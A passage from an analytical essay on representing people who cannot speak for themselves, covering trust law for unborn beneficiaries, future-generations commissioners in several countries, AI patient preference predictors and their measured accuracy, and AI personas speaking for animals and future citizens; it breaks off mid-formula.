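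Benefit can mean more than money. In 1968 the Court of Appeal refused to move two family trusts to Jersey, where they would have paid less tax. Lord Denning, one of the judges, thought it mattered more to the children to grow up in England than to be a little richer.

The Uniform Trust Code, a model law that most US states have adopted in some form, often makes a court hearing unnecessary. Under section 304, someone with a "substantially identical interest" in a particular question may represent and bind an unborn person, but only if the two have no conflict of interest. In the example above, the adult son could probably represent any future siblings in deciding whether the trustee should sell a run-down building, because a good price would help them all equally. He could not agree on their behalf that the trust should benefit only children already born, because he would then get everything.

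The code also lets a court appoint a representative if nobody suitable is available. That representative may consider benefits to living family members, so the unborn do not always have a representative loyal only to them. A person who learns of her representative's consent can normally object before it takes effect, but someone not yet born cannot.

Under the 1958 Act, a judge can give approval on behalf of people not yet born, and this binds them as firmly as their own consent would. The law also largely avoids the non-identity problem, because it identifies people by a description, such as "my daughter's children", and judges consider how whoever fits it would fare.

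Governments cannot simply claim this authority, though. A judge in a trust case deals with a known fund, a small group and a change whose effects an accountant can estimate. The present generation would also fail section 304's test on most of the questions that matter. Under the Risky Policy, for example, today's voters would have a clear conflict of interest, because they would get cheap electricity while their distant descendants were exposed to the radiation.

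### Public bodies that speak for future generations

Several countries have therefore created separate bodies to look after future people's interests. Four of the best known differ greatly in their powers and in how long they have lasted:

| Body | What it could do | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Israel's Commission for Future Generations | Investigate government bodies, and review and delay bills on anything except defence and foreign affairs | Parliament created it in 2001 and ended it after one term |
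| Hungary's ombudsman for future generations | Suspend official decisions affecting the environment and seek action from the Constitutional Court | Parliament created the post in 2008, then replaced it from 2012 with a deputy in a general ombudsman's office |
| Wales's Future Generations Commissioner | Review public bodies and make recommendations that they must answer publicly | In office since 2016 |
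| Finland's Committee for the Future | Examine the government's long-term plans, through 17 members of parliament from all parties | Operating since 1993 |

The two bodies with blocking powers, in Israel and Hungary, lasted only a few years, while the two that mainly advise have survived. *Institutional Innovations for Future Generations* (Averchenkova, Hickey et al., 2026) reports that both lost their positions after politicians came to see them as too intrusive. Critics in Israel also objected to the commission's funding. Four cases are too few to establish a rule, and Hungary was merging all its specialist ombudsmen under a new constitution at the time. But a parliament that creates such a body can usually abolish it, and has most reason to do so when the body gets in its way.

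Finland's committee may have survived partly because its members are politicians who answer to voters. Gonzalez-Ricoy and Rey doubt that it represents future generations at all, since it promotes long-term thinking in general rather than acting specifically for people not yet born.

The Welsh commissioner's strongest tool is a review under section 20 of the Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015. A public body that rejects a recommendation from a review must publish its reasons. The first commissioner used this power only twice in her seven-year term. Future Generations Wales' *Section 20 Review* (2026) lists another review, Project Ynni (Welsh for "energy"). The office's budget under the first commissioner peaked at £1.8 million, which is not much for checking the long-term decisions of a country's public services.

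Advice can still influence a decision. In 2019 the Welsh government abandoned a £1.4 billion plan for 22.5 kilometres of new M4 motorway around Newport, and the first minister said that the 2015 Act had been instrumental. The commissioner at the time had argued that the money should go to public transport. But a later government can reconsider, and in October 2026 her successor, Derek Walker, issued a public warning titled *Don't take Wales backwards* before an announcement about the M4.

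In November 2026 Walker also called for a pause in approvals of new AI data centres in Wales until national guidance and safeguards were in place (Price, 2026, *Future Generations Commissioner calls for pause on all AI data centres*). A countryside charity soon supported him (Shipton, 2026, *Countryside charity joins call for moratorium on new data centres in Wales*). Unlike the Israeli commissioner, who could hold up a bill, Walker has to persuade ministers to impose the pause.

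Most other bodies are weaker still. The political scientist Michael Rose, in *Institutional Proxy Representatives of Future Generations* (2024), found that they can usually voice what they take to be future people's interests but often can't do much when ignored. Averchenkova and colleagues add that these bodies tend to take part when governments set an agenda or evaluate results, and seldom while ministers draft and adopt policy. The same researchers suggest that governments should have to consider such advice at the critical stages of a decision and explain publicly if they reject it.

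### Promises from the UN and the EU

In September 2024 the members of the United Nations adopted a Declaration on Future Generations, which defines future generations as those that do not yet exist. They promised to protect these people's needs and interests, but the declaration is not legally binding. It mentions a proposal for a UN envoy for future generations but does not create the post.

The European Union appointed its first Commissioner for Intergenerational Fairness in 2024, and the European Commission published a strategy on the subject in March 2026. CFG praises the strategy's plans to use forecasts and scenarios in policymaking but criticizes it for mainly serving young people alive today. CFG argues that the strategy contains no commitment to represent people born in the future and barely addresses how to involve them in present decisions. EU institutions already use a "youth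 check" to assess how proposals would affect young people, and CFG wants a similar assessment for generations not yet born.

This criticism is largely fair. Young people can speak for themselves and many can vote, and their interests sometimes conflict with those of later generations. Gonzalez-Ricoy and Rey observe that young people today may prefer spending on adaptations such as sea walls, which will help them within decades, to cutting emissions, which mostly helps people later. A government that consulted only the young might therefore neglect people born in 2150.

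CFG goes too far, however, when it says that people alive today cannot represent those born in the future, because that would also rule out the commissioners it recommends. A better objection is that being young does not by itself qualify someone to represent future people. A teenager's interests may be close enough to those of a child born in 2030 for a decision about schools or housing in 2045, but her age makes almost no difference for a decision about nuclear waste in 2600.

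### Representatives whom nobody chose

A member of parliament can claim to speak for her voters because they elected her and can remove her, but future people can neither elect nor remove a representative. Gonzalez-Ricoy and Rey warn that a representative whom future people cannot correct may advance her own agenda in their name. Even a sincere representative may be wrong, because future people will disagree among themselves, as living people do.

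Future Generations Wales' *Future Generations Annual Report 2025-2026* (2026) opens with a foreword by "Ameerah", an invented ten-year-old living in Wales in 2050. She thanks people in the 2020s for making the difficult decisions that gave her clean air and a good life. Nobody will mistake her for a real child, and the device is harmless as campaigning. But an office that writes the words of the people it represents cannot learn from them that it made a mistake, and AI systems that speak as future people could make such invented approval far more convincing.

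The motorway case shows how hard it can be to tell whose interests a representative is promoting. The commissioner argued, among other things, that a quarter of Welsh families have no car and would gain more from better public transport. That may be true, but those families are alive now and can vote, and somebody born in 2100 might have preferred the road.

Political theorists have looked for sources of legitimacy that do not require an election. Andrew Rehfeld argues that someone becomes a representative when the relevant audience accepts her as one. In 1993 the Supreme Court of the Philippines allowed a group of children, acting through their parents, to challenge logging licences on behalf of themselves and future generations. Only the court could give them standing, and it did so by accepting them as representatives. But acceptance alone is too weak a test, because a court or parliament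 could also accept an oil company as the representative of future generations. There must also be a good reason for choosing one candidate over another.

Shared interests or commitments could provide that reason. Some theorists would reserve seats in parliament for young people, as Morocco has done for people under 40, but studies are mixed on whether the young care more than the old about the distant future. Andrew Dobson proposed special seats that only members of environmental organisations could vote for or hold. This would give environmentalists more political power than other citizens, and they might overlook things that they dislike but future people need.

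Philip Pettit suggests a different model, in which a representative is more like a juror. If a juror is impartial and well informed, her verdict indicates what other citizens would have decided in her place, even though nobody elected her to carry out their wishes. Gonzalez-Ricoy and Rey think an independent office could represent future people in this way if it had a narrow remit, relevant expertise and protection from political pressure. Israel's commission had a very wide remit. A narrower one might cover only what future people will almost certainly need, such as safe water and the ability to govern themselves. This would be a public version of treating an unconscious stranger according to what nearly everyone wants.

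However, expertise does not settle conflicts of value. An environmental lawyer can tell a government whether a dam will silt up, but not how many jobs today would justify the silting. Averchenkova and colleagues cite proposals for randomly selected citizens to hear evidence and discuss such conflicts. In *Considering Future Generations in Democratic Governance*, Tasaki and Kameyama (2024) describe research by Maija Setälä, who thinks inclusive discussion can help people avoid misrepresenting future generations' interests but may do less to stop them from neglecting those interests. For example, people can understand that a debt will burden their grandchildren and still vote for it.

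In *Who Should Represent Future Generations in Climate Planning?* (2022), the philosophers Morten Byskov and Keith Hyams proposed choosing representatives for future generations from communities that climate change has already harmed. They argued that a representative should be someone future people could reasonably be expected to accept, which requires knowledge and experience similar to theirs and the motivation to act for them. For example, a family that has lost its farm to the sea knows from experience what rising water does to a community, while a lawyer in a capital city may know it only from reports.

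This is hypothetical consent again, so Dworkin's objection applies. Future people have not accepted anyone as a representative, and their imagined acceptance cannot give these communities authority over them. But experience and motivation, the reasons behind that imagined acceptance, are still good reasons to appoint someone, and living people can check them.

Under the trust-law test, the proposal works best for questions such as how governments should run a relocation, where people who have had to leave a flooded island have much the same interest as later islanders. The two groups' interests differ over how to divide a fixed budget between houses for displaced families now and lower emissions for people in 2150. The displaced people need the houses, and it would be unfair to expect them to argue against getting them. Their experience of flooding also gives them no special insight into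 nuclear waste or public debt.

A representative's powers determine how much legitimacy she needs. A commissioner who can only demand an answer from the government needs a good reason for holding the post, but not authority from future people, since she takes nothing away from them. One who can delay laws needs closer supervision by parliament or the courts, because delay can also harm future people, such as by holding up a flood barrier. No representative should have the power to accept a serious risk on future people's behalf. If the government imposes such a risk, it should have to defend the decision as its own, without claiming that anyone consented for them.

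Governments can sometimes leave later generations a chance to refuse a decision for themselves. French law requires the country's planned underground store for nuclear waste to remain reversible for at least a century, so that people born in the meantime can change the plan or remove the waste. They would have to pay for this, though, and people born in 2600 will probably find the store already sealed.

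## How well AI can predict what a patient would choose

Unlike people not yet born, a patient who has recently lost capacity may have had decades to form opinions. Even so, surrogates in studies correctly predicted what patients would want only 68% of the time. Bioethicists have proposed two kinds of preference predictor that might do better. One would infer a patient's wishes from what similar people want, and the other from her own records and writing.

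### Predicting from what similar people want

The idea goes back to 2007, when Shalowitz and colleagues tested a rule that needs no computer. It predicts that patients would want life-saving treatment if it gave them at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate, and would otherwise refuse it. They based the rule on American surveys, including one in which 75% of adults said they would not want doctors to keep them alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. On scenarios from earlier studies, the rule matched patients' answers 78.5% of the time, and the patients' own surrogates matched them 78.4% of the time.

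That rule treats everyone with the same prognosis alike. Rid and Wendler (2014), in *Treatment Decision Making for Incapacitated Patients*, described how to build a predictor that accounts for differences between people. Researchers would first survey a representative sample of adults, asking each 110 to 130 questions. Most would be about the respondent, including her age, education, religion, health and experience of hospitals. A few would be about her general goals, such as whether she would accept a shorter life to preserve its quality.

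The remaining questions would describe 10 to 20 situations in which the respondent could no longer decide for herself, and ask whether she would want treatment and how strongly. Each situation would specify how impaired she was, how burdensome the treatment would be, what condition it might leave her in, how likely that was and how long it would last. Statisticians would then model how people's characteristics correlate with their answers. A doctor would enter a patient's details, for example that she is 57, went to college and is unconscious after a head injury with less than a 1% chance of recovery. The model would return the probability that she would want treatment.

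In one study of 401 people, the average person's preferences predicted what an individual wanted as accurately as the surrogate that individual had chosen. Rid and Wendler expected, with some reason, that a model that also used personal characteristics would do better. Research in other fields had found statistical formulas to be as good as expert judgment about 40% of the time and better the rest of the time.

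They also foresaw three problems. Doctors may disagree about whether a patient's impairment is moderate or severe, and the prediction could depend on which they enter. Relatives have to supply some of the details, and a devout son, for example, may overstate how religious his mother was. People who avoid thinking about incapacity may refuse to take the survey, so the predictor could be least reliable for them. They are also the patients who most need it, because they are the least likely to have left instructions.

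### Predicting from the patient's own words

Critics' more basic objection was that a patient may not share the values of people who resemble her. In response, *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp et al., 2024) proposed a predictor based on material from the individual patient. The paper describes S, a married woman of 26 in a persistent vegetative state after a cardiac arrest. Her husband and parents disagree about whether she would want to continue tube feeding. A survey-based predictor might find that most women of her age and background would want to stop, while a personalised one might predict from S's own writing that she would want to continue.

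The developers would start with a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, which is trained on a vast amount of text to predict what comes next. They would then collect text that S wrote or that describes her. Her medical records and her answers to questions about hypothetical treatments would be the most relevant, but the developers could also add her emails, blog posts, social media activity, and browsing and purchasing histories.

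Next they would fine-tune the model, training it further on this material to make its answers more like hers. They could give the medical material more weight by training on it more times. Doctors or relatives would then ask the model which treatment S would want. It could also estimate how certain she would be and how much she would want her family involved in the decision.

If S had not agreed to this while she had capacity, her surrogate might agree for her, or the developers could limit themselves to what she had made public. Earp and colleagues thought such a predictor would probably be more accurate than one based on a survey. They also thought it would not depend on S resembling anyone else, provided there was enough material about her.

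### What the tests measured

In the largest test so far, *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), Starke and colleagues trained three models to predict whether a person would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. The data came from 1,811 people in Switzerland who had taken part in a survey on health and ageing. One model used only demographic details, one used information that hospital records are likely to contain, and one added richer information about personal preferences. The researchers repeatedly trained the models on four-fifths of the respondents and tested them on the rest. The best average accuracy was 70.6%, and all three models did better than the respondents' partners.

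The models predicted answers they had not seen. But most older people in Switzerland want resuscitation, according to *Older adults’ medical preferences for the end of life*, which drew on the same survey programme. Answering "yes" for everyone would therefore have been right more than half the time. The best model was about 11 percentage points more accurate than that if 60% of the respondents wanted resuscitation, but fewer than three points more accurate if 68% did.

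The experiment by Sim and colleagues produced a higher figure, 86.7%, but measured something different. Fifteen people aged 40 or over trained an AI agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o to act as their proxy by telling it about their preferences. They then considered resuscitation in five scenarios, ranging from a treatable infection to the last weeks of an illness when relatives disagreed. According to Asia Research News' *Speaking for patients who cannot speak for themselves*, participants fixed their choice before they saw the agent's, so they were not simply agreeing with it.

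However, the participants had only just told the agent what they wanted, and they could adjust those preferences between rounds. The 86.7% measures how well an agent can follow someone who can still explain what she wants. The agent may not have needed to learn much about each person. Most people would want resuscitation during a treatable infection and many would refuse it with weeks to live, so an agent could match a lot of answers from the scenario alone. Participants and agent disagreed over guilt towards family, cost and the real odds of recovery. A doctor would most need help with the first two, because they are personal.

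The National University of Singapore is developing a personalised predictor and cites the 86.7% figure as an early result. NUS Medicine's page *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* describes a system that would learn from a person's responses to structured scenarios and show the values behind each recommendation. One of its aims is to help people who are growing old alone.

Researchers can also test a model by asking people to choose between two imaginary treatments with different risks and benefits, then checking whether the model can predict their choices. Cheng found in *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* that GPT-4 was right about 70% of the time. In one experiment, its accuracy rose from 53% with five sample questions to 64% with ten, then levelled off. But Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues described the 70% in *CAN AI LEARN PATIENT PREFERENCES?* as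 a result for average choices among people with similar preferences. They considered it unclear whether a model could predict the choices of individuals who differ from one another.

### Scoring 70% without knowing the patient

Suppose 100 patients have lost capacity, and 70 of them would want a certain treatment. A program that always answers "treat" can be compared with the patients' relatives, who try to judge each case:

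| | Right about the 70 who want treatment | Right about the 30 who would refuse | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer "treat" | 70 | 0 | 70% |
| Ask a relative | 55 | 13 | 68% |

The program scores higher without using any information about the patients, but it is wrong about all 30 who would refuse. The relatives' answers are much more informative. They say "refuse" in 28 cases and are right in 13 of them, or 46%. A relative's "refuse" should therefore raise a doctor's estimate of the chance of refusal from the 30% she would assume without asking to 46%, though the patient is still slightly more likely to want the treatment.

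If the hospital treated everyone, 30 people would get treatment they did not want. Always following the relatives would reduce that to 17, but another 15 people would miss treatment they did want. Which policy is better depends on how bad each mistake is. In *Cruzan*, the US Supreme Court's majority thought it worse to stop treatment wrongly, and a hospital that agrees might reasonably treat everyone. But it would not need software to do that, and it should not claim to be following each patient's wishes.

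Anyone testing a predictor should therefore report its accuracy separately for people who want the treatment and people who refuse it, along with the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer. For example, Shalowitz and colleagues' rule matched surrogates' accuracy using only the patient's prognosis, but it would be wrong about every patient who wanted to stay alive in a permanent coma.

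### Simulated people and the average answer

Researchers in other fields already use language models to simulate people by giving the model a description of someone (a persona) and asking it to answer questions as that person would. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, found that much of the accuracy reported for these simulations comes from predicting the average answer to each question.

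Suppose a survey asks people to rate from 0 to 100 how much they would want a ventilator. The average answer is 30, but Joan would answer 70. A model that predicts about 30 for everyone will be fairly close for most people. It will also correctly predict that ventilators are less popular than antibiotics. But it will miss that Joan's answer is 40 points above the average, which is what her doctors need to know.

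Ahn and colleagues compared a language model's predictions with the average human answer in four public datasets, mostly about political attitudes, economic choices and social science experiments. In all four, the average answer predicted people's responses better than the model did, by 1.1 to 2.9 points on a 100-point scale. The model's predictions accounted for only about 2% to 11% of the variation in how people differed from the average.

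These differences don't appear to be mostly random. If they were, no model could predict them. In one dataset, about 2,000 people answered the same questions twice, typically four weeks apart, and 61% of the variation persisted. Most of this lasting variation was specific to the question, as when someone likes jazz more than most people do but cilantro less. The language model recovered about a tenth of this question-specific variation, while people's own earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58%.

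Longer descriptions of each person helped only a little. In one dataset, the model accounted for 0.1% of the variation with no description, 2.2% with demographic details and 4.4% with all of the person's earlier survey records. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did no better than the older GPT-4.1. Stronger models have since replaced all three and may score better, but these results give no sign that a newer model alone will solve the problem.

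The findings on fine-tuning matter most for the personalised predictor. Ahn and colleagues found that two fine-tuned models were worse than the original versions at recovering the question-specific differences. One of them gave answers that varied almost as much as real people's, but it matched them to the wrong people more often than before. Its developers had trained it on many participants' survey answers, whereas a predictor for S would learn from her own material, so this was not a direct test of that design. Still, it shows that fine-tuning can make a simulation look more lifelike while making it less accurate.

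Ahn and colleagues could not tell whether the personas lacked the necessary information or the model failed to use it. Some evidence supports the second explanation. An ordinary statistical model using the same records accounted for two to three times as much of the variation, though it also learned from other people's answers to the same question. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), researchers gave language models 20 examples of a person's decisions about who should receive a donated kidney, but this hardly helped the models predict that person's other decisions. Simpler models fitted to the same 20 examples were right about 82% of the time in one version of the task and 76% in another. A hospital that wants a predictor might therefore do better with a plain statistical model and answers to relevant questions than with a chatbot trained on a patient's emails.

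The average-answer problem is also easy to overlook in published figures. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026), a reply to critics, cites a study that used interviews to simulate about 1,000 people and gives its accuracy as about 85%. According to Ahn and colleagues, the simulations reproduced people's answers 85% as accurately as the people themselves did when asked again two weeks later. If people repeat 80% of their answers, the simulations were right 68% of the time. Ahn and colleagues also reviewed 52 papers that applied such simulations. Only six compared the predictions with each person's answers to several questions, and none of those reported how accurate the average answer would have been.

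### Searching for evidence instead of predicting

If a patient's own writing does contain evidence of what she wanted, her doctors could read it themselves. In *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, Marchegiani (2026) uses this point to argue against the personalised predictor. She imagines Alice, who is unconscious and brain damaged after a car crash. Life support might save her, but she would be completely paralysed.

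In one version of the case, Alice had recently messaged a close friend that she could think of nothing worse than being paralysed and attached to a machine. The predictor is then unnecessary, because the doctors can read the message. They can also see when she wrote it, to whom, and whether she was joking, all of which fine-tuning discards. In another version, Alice never wrote anything relevant. The predictor would still give an answer, but would have to base it on patterns in other people's writing. It would then do the same job as a survey-based predictor, but less transparently and perhaps in Alice's own style.

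Marchegiani thinks the most realistic case is one where the evidence of a patient's wishes is mixed. Suppose Alice spent most of her life in a church that considers it a sin to withdraw life support from paralysed people, and often said that she agreed. More recently, she confided her doubts to a friend while telling her family what they wanted to hear. A model trained on all her messages would probably repeat the view she expressed most often, even if she no longer held it.

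She proposes a "patient preference retriever" instead. It would search Alice's messages for relevant statements and show them word for word, with the date, the source and a link to the original. It would sort them into evidence for and against treatment, and the family and doctors would decide what they meant.

The weak point in this argument is that evidence often comes in pieces too small to quote. Three hundred messages might show that Alice kept giving up comfort for independence, even though no single message would persuade anybody. A model could in principle combine such hints better than exhausted relatives working from a list of excerpts. Ahn and colleagues' results suggest that language models are not yet good at this, so Marchegiani's conclusion is sound for now, even if her dilemma leaves out this possibility.

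Earp and colleagues suggest that a predictor could also give reasons. For example, it might cite a 1990 email in which a man called John wrote that he would never want to be kept alive like his friend's father, who could not communicate after a stroke. This would be a good reason if the email exists. But language models can generate references to emails that don't exist, and Marchegiani points out that nobody can yet reliably trace a fine-tuned model's answer to a particular document. Somebody would have to search for the email to check, so it makes sense to build the search tool first.

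A retriever also interprets what it finds. Marchegiani's sample output lists Alice's organ donor registration as evidence that she may not have wanted life-sustaining treatment, and an email saying that faith is a big part of who she is as evidence that she may have. Neither conclusion follows. Many organ donors, for example, want doctors to do everything possible for them first. A surrogate reading the list could notice these bad inferences, whereas a fine-tuned model might give a confident answer without showing them.

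### Private messages and changing minds

Both tools would need access to material the patient may never have meant her family to see. A search of Alice's messages could reveal an affair, her sexual orientation or a loss of faith. Marchegiani accepts that her retriever increases this risk because it shows the original words. She suggests that an impartial person bound by confidentiality could review the results first.

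Earp and colleagues reply that people can give permission in advance and exclude whatever they like, and that a hospital could run the software on its own computers without sending data to a company. This deals with the risk of leaks, but much of Alice's inbox came from other people, who did not agree to a search. Neither did the friend she told about her fear of paralysis. An advance permission should cover who may see the results as well as what the software may read, and the reviewer should remove other people's secrets.

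Critics also doubt that online material shows what patients really value, since many people present a flattering version of their lives on social media. Earp and colleagues answer that some people express themselves more honestly online than in person. They add that advance care planning has the same weakness, because a woman discussing her wishes in front of her children may exaggerate how much she cares about family and religion. This is a fair point, though a doctor can ask her follow-up questions or see her alone, which isn't possible with an old post.

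Preferences also change, and people are often poor at predicting what they will want once they are ill. A predictor trained on healthy people's opinions will reproduce their mistakes. Earp and colleagues reply that human surrogates and advance directives face the same problem. A predictor could use messages from the past few weeks, so it might be more up to date than a directive, which may be many years old. However, Marchegiani's example shows that a model will not necessarily give recent messages more weight than a lifetime of older ones.

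Some of the instability comes from the software. The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin has argued that irrelevant changes in wording, such as how polite a question is, can alter a model's answer. If a model recommends treatment when a nurse asks but advises against it when a surgeon asks, the hospital has learned nothing about the patient. Earp and colleagues acknowledge the problem and think that systematic testing and combining the answers to several prompts could reduce it. A hospital should at least see how much the answers varied.

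Earp and colleagues propose testing predictors the way researchers have tested surrogates, by comparing their predictions with capable people's own answers to hypothetical cases. Where possible, they would also include people who are close to losing capacity, and compare predictions based on older data with what these people say shortly before losing it and after any recovery. Some critics want certainty that a prediction is correct, but Earp and colleagues reasonably respond that no surrogate could offer that.

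Others object to the resources that predictors would take. Funer and Hempeler consider a deliberate instruction better than any inference, so they want developers to put at least as much effort into helping people write one. Earp and colleagues think that companies will develop the underlying technology anyway. They argue that even a predictor no more accurate than relatives could be quicker, ease the burden of deciding and help patients who have no relatives. Helping patients without relatives is the strongest reason, but they need a predictor that is more accurate than the average answer. No predictor that uses a patient's own writing has yet clearly met that standard for treatment decisions.

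### Using a prediction in a best-interests decision

Wilkinson and colleagues proposed that predictions about children should inform a judgment of their best interests without settling it. The same approach would suit adults, at least while predictors remain this weak. In a best-interests decision under English law, a prediction would be one more piece of evidence about the patient's past wishes, so a mistaken prediction would do less damage than if it decided the matter alone.

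Suppose Joan's hospital trains a predictor on what she wrote before she developed dementia, and it gives a 78% chance that she would refuse antibiotics for her pneumonia. The doctors should first check what it predicts for a typical woman of her age in the same condition. If that figure is 75%, Joan's own words have made almost no difference, and the doctors have mainly learned what other people think. If it is 40%, something in her writing has raised the prediction a great deal, and they should ask to see it. They would still have to consider how much she enjoys her life now, which was not in the training data.

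The number could also affect Peter. Some surrogates find it easier to carry out a patient's wishes than to choose for her, so he might be relieved to hear that she would probably have refused. But 78% also means a more than one-in-five chance that the prediction is wrong. Rid and Wendler thought that such a figure might increase some relatives' distress, and called for a controlled trial to test this.

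If a patient has no family and left no writing, a survey-based figure may be the only evidence of what she would have wanted. Her doctors should describe it as what most people in her position want and keep looking for someone who knew her.

Several commentators on the personalised predictor have suggested that it would be better used to draft advance directives for people who still have capacity, who would then correct and approve the drafts. Ahn and colleagues' results support this, since people's earlier answers to a question predicted their later ones far better than a language model did. At 70, Joan could have read a draft stating that she would refuse antibiotics if she had dementia, and crossed out that statement if it was wrong.

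## AI systems that speak for animals and people not yet born

Joan could have corrected a draft of her wishes, but neither a koala nor someone who will be born in 2100 can correct a chatbot that speaks as them.

*From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that most research on AI representatives treats the preferences people express as the correct answer. Tests of patient preference predictors do the same. If the represented party has never stated a preference, there is nothing to compare the AI's answers with. A developer could not meaningfully claim that a koala chatbot was 70% accurate, because nobody knows which answers would be correct.

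Ecologists can still check some of the chatbot's claims. Suppose it tells a council that koalas climb higher to escape a fire and would rather lose a feeding tree than cross a road, so the council should close the road. Ecologists know how koalas behave in fires, and they could track koalas to see which ones cross roads for food. But deciding whether to close the road means weighing koalas' interests against drivers', and koalas have no view on that. Researchers cannot even observe the behaviour of a person who will be born in 2100.

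### Where the words come from

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) usefully describes a chatbot as playing a character based on the human writing in its training data. If a developer tells a chatbot to speak as a river, it will produce roughly what people might write if they imagined a river talking, with no input from the river itself.

Developers create the character by writing instructions, known as the prompt. For *Probing More-Than-Human Representation in Crisis Resilience Planning* (2026), Tran, Wong and colleagues made a talking koala by interviewing specialists, sorting the interviews into themes, and writing a prompt that set out the koala's identity, tone, knowledge and limits. For a workshop described in EU Policy Lab's *Many futures, many voices* (2026), European Commission staff created four young Europeans from 2040, called Zane, Rowan, Nova and Cypher, based on early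 signs of political, technological and social change. Like Ameerah, the invented child in the Welsh commissioner's report, these characters say what living people prepared them to say, but unlike her, they can answer questions.

The designer also chooses the character's interests. A river could have an interest in clean water, in flooding its plain, or in keeping its present course, and an engineer may have to sacrifice one for another. Sensors could let the chatbot report the oxygen level accurately, but they cannot detect whether the river would mind a dam, or whether it has interests at all. The law does not settle this either. Many countries are experimenting with legal rights for rivers and other natural entities, but Melbourne Law School's *How do we speak for nature?* says it remains unclear who may represent nature, how, or for what purpose.

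Developers can change a character's views through training, before they write a prompt. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, gave a model extra training meant to make it more compassionate towards animals, and tested it with 26 questions about animal welfare. *Assert, don't describe* (2026) examines how the wording of training text affects a model's reasoning about animals. One pair of sentences presents freeing animals from a ventilation system either as a moral duty or as a protocol that prevents obstruction and contamination. Two companies could therefore give their models the same prompt to speak for a pig and get quite different demands.

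### A right to speak and a right to decide

Scheuermann and Aristidou (2024), in *Could AI Speak on Behalf of Future Humans?*, an article in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, propose using AI to represent parties whom decision-makers rarely hear, including future generations and nature. They call the resulting speech, text or video "AI Voice". They distinguish a right to voice, which lets an AI system offer views and analysis, from a right to decide, which lets it do things like vote. Combining the two gives four roles:

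| Role | Right to voice | Right to decide | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitator | No | No | Sets aside time on the agenda for absent parties' concerns |
| Consultant | Yes | No | Predicts how a growing city would affect wildlife and recommends changes |
| Optimizer | No | Yes | Divides money between conservation projects according to set measures |
| Collaborator | Yes | Yes | Proposes and votes on ways to protect species, as a member of a board |

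Scheuermann and Aristidou accept that the two roles with a right to decide raise harder ethical questions. They want stakeholders and experts to determine which rights a system gets, and call for openness about its training data.

The distinction is useful because, as with human representatives, a right to decide needs a stronger justification than a right to speak. But Scheuermann and Aristidou are too generous in expecting the optimizer to distribute money objectively. Somebody has to choose the measures and so decide, for example, whether saving one rare frog matters more than improving the habitat of thousands of common birds. The software would then apply that person's opinion without anyone having to defend it at the meeting.

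Even a right to speak can influence the outcome. In *The Empty Chair* (Fulay and Roy, 2025), 19 students at an assembly on campus sustainability used software that transcribed their discussion, invented people whom their ideas might affect, and generated those people's objections. Several of the invented people owned small businesses, and two groups of students then recommended asking an expert panel what sustainability policies would cost such businesses. The students generally found the tool useful, but some thought its questions were too general, and one feared it would become a poor substitute for inviting a wider range of people.

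That student had a point, since the organisers could have invited a real shopkeeper. Using AI to represent a person from 2100 is easier to justify, because nobody can invite her. But she can't complain if the AI misrepresents her, whereas a real shopkeeper might hear about the invented one and object.

### A talking koala in a planning exercise

Tran and colleagues tested their koala with 15 researchers who study how people interact with computers. Working in three groups, the researchers first discussed, without using AI, how to include a non-human perspective in planning for bushfires. Two groups chose a gum tree and the third chose a platypus, and none of their ideas required the tree or the platypus to talk. The gum tree groups suggested tools such as fire simulations and videos of the tree's life over time. The platypus group suggested cameras worn by animals and stories about a day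 in the platypus's life.

Each group then spent 10 to 15 minutes questioning the koala by voice. Its American accent, female-sounding voice and chatty style made it seem like an ordinary chatbot. People hesitated to speak while it was talking, so they talked less to one another and it became the centre of the discussion. They also found it more like a teacher than an advocate, and thought an advocate should challenge human assumptions.

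In a second version, one person wore a headset that showed the koala in its surroundings, while the others watched on a screen. Seeing the koala in context, such as crossing a road, made its situation easier to understand. But the koala barely moved, and one participant worried about turning animals into "Disney characters". Some thought a ranger or narrator might be a more suitable speaker in certain settings. Participants also wanted to know where the koala's information came from, and doubted that one koala could speak for a whole population, let alone other species.

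This was a small study of people who design such tools, and it did not test whether the koala led to better plans. It does show a danger in improving these characters, because an Australian accent and more natural movement would make the koala more convincing without making its script more accurate.

At the EU Policy Lab workshop, participants objected that it is hard to design policies for people whose values are largely unknown. The richest conversations were about objects from the characters' backpacks, such as a visor that limits the senses, because participants had to work out for themselves what the objects were for. Some of the characters' answers felt too specific. Nobody knows what a character such as Nova would want in 2040, and a confident answer hides that uncertainty.

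But these characters may not be very persuasive. In *AI-Generated Letters from the Future*, Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned American parents to read about two possible climates in 2050. Some read a factual report, and others read an AI-generated letter describing the same futures, written as if by a stranger in 2050 or by their own child, whose name and age they had supplied. Both letters increased parents' empathy for future generations, but neither had a detectable effect on their support for climate policy or on whether they donated a 50-cent bonus to charity.

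The analysis covered only the 1,654 parents who read about both futures. The report group had 659 of these parents, but the letter groups had 515 and 480, so the parents who finished the letters may have been unusual. One letter is also much less exposure than months of conversation with an invented grandchild. Still, the experiment does not support the idea that a message from the future will easily change people's votes.

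### Voting for people's long-term interests

A citizen of 2100 has no stated views to follow, so an AI system that represents her has to judge what would be good for her. Political theorists call a representative who does this a trustee, and one who follows constituents' expressed views a delegate. Fulay and colleagues compared the two roles using invented present-day voters.

They had GPT-4o write biographies of 100 Americans. Four models then voted on behalf of each one. Ten of the proposals were contested, such as raising the minimum wage, and five concerned matters on which experts largely agree, such as the safety of genetically modified food. As a delegate, the model predicted how the person would vote. As a trustee, it scored how good a "yes" and a "no" would be for that person, from 0 to 100, in each of the next six five-year periods. The researchers combined the six scores, u₀ to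 u₅, into a total:

U = u₀ + αu₁ + α²u₂ + α³u₃ + α⁴u₄ + α⁵u₅

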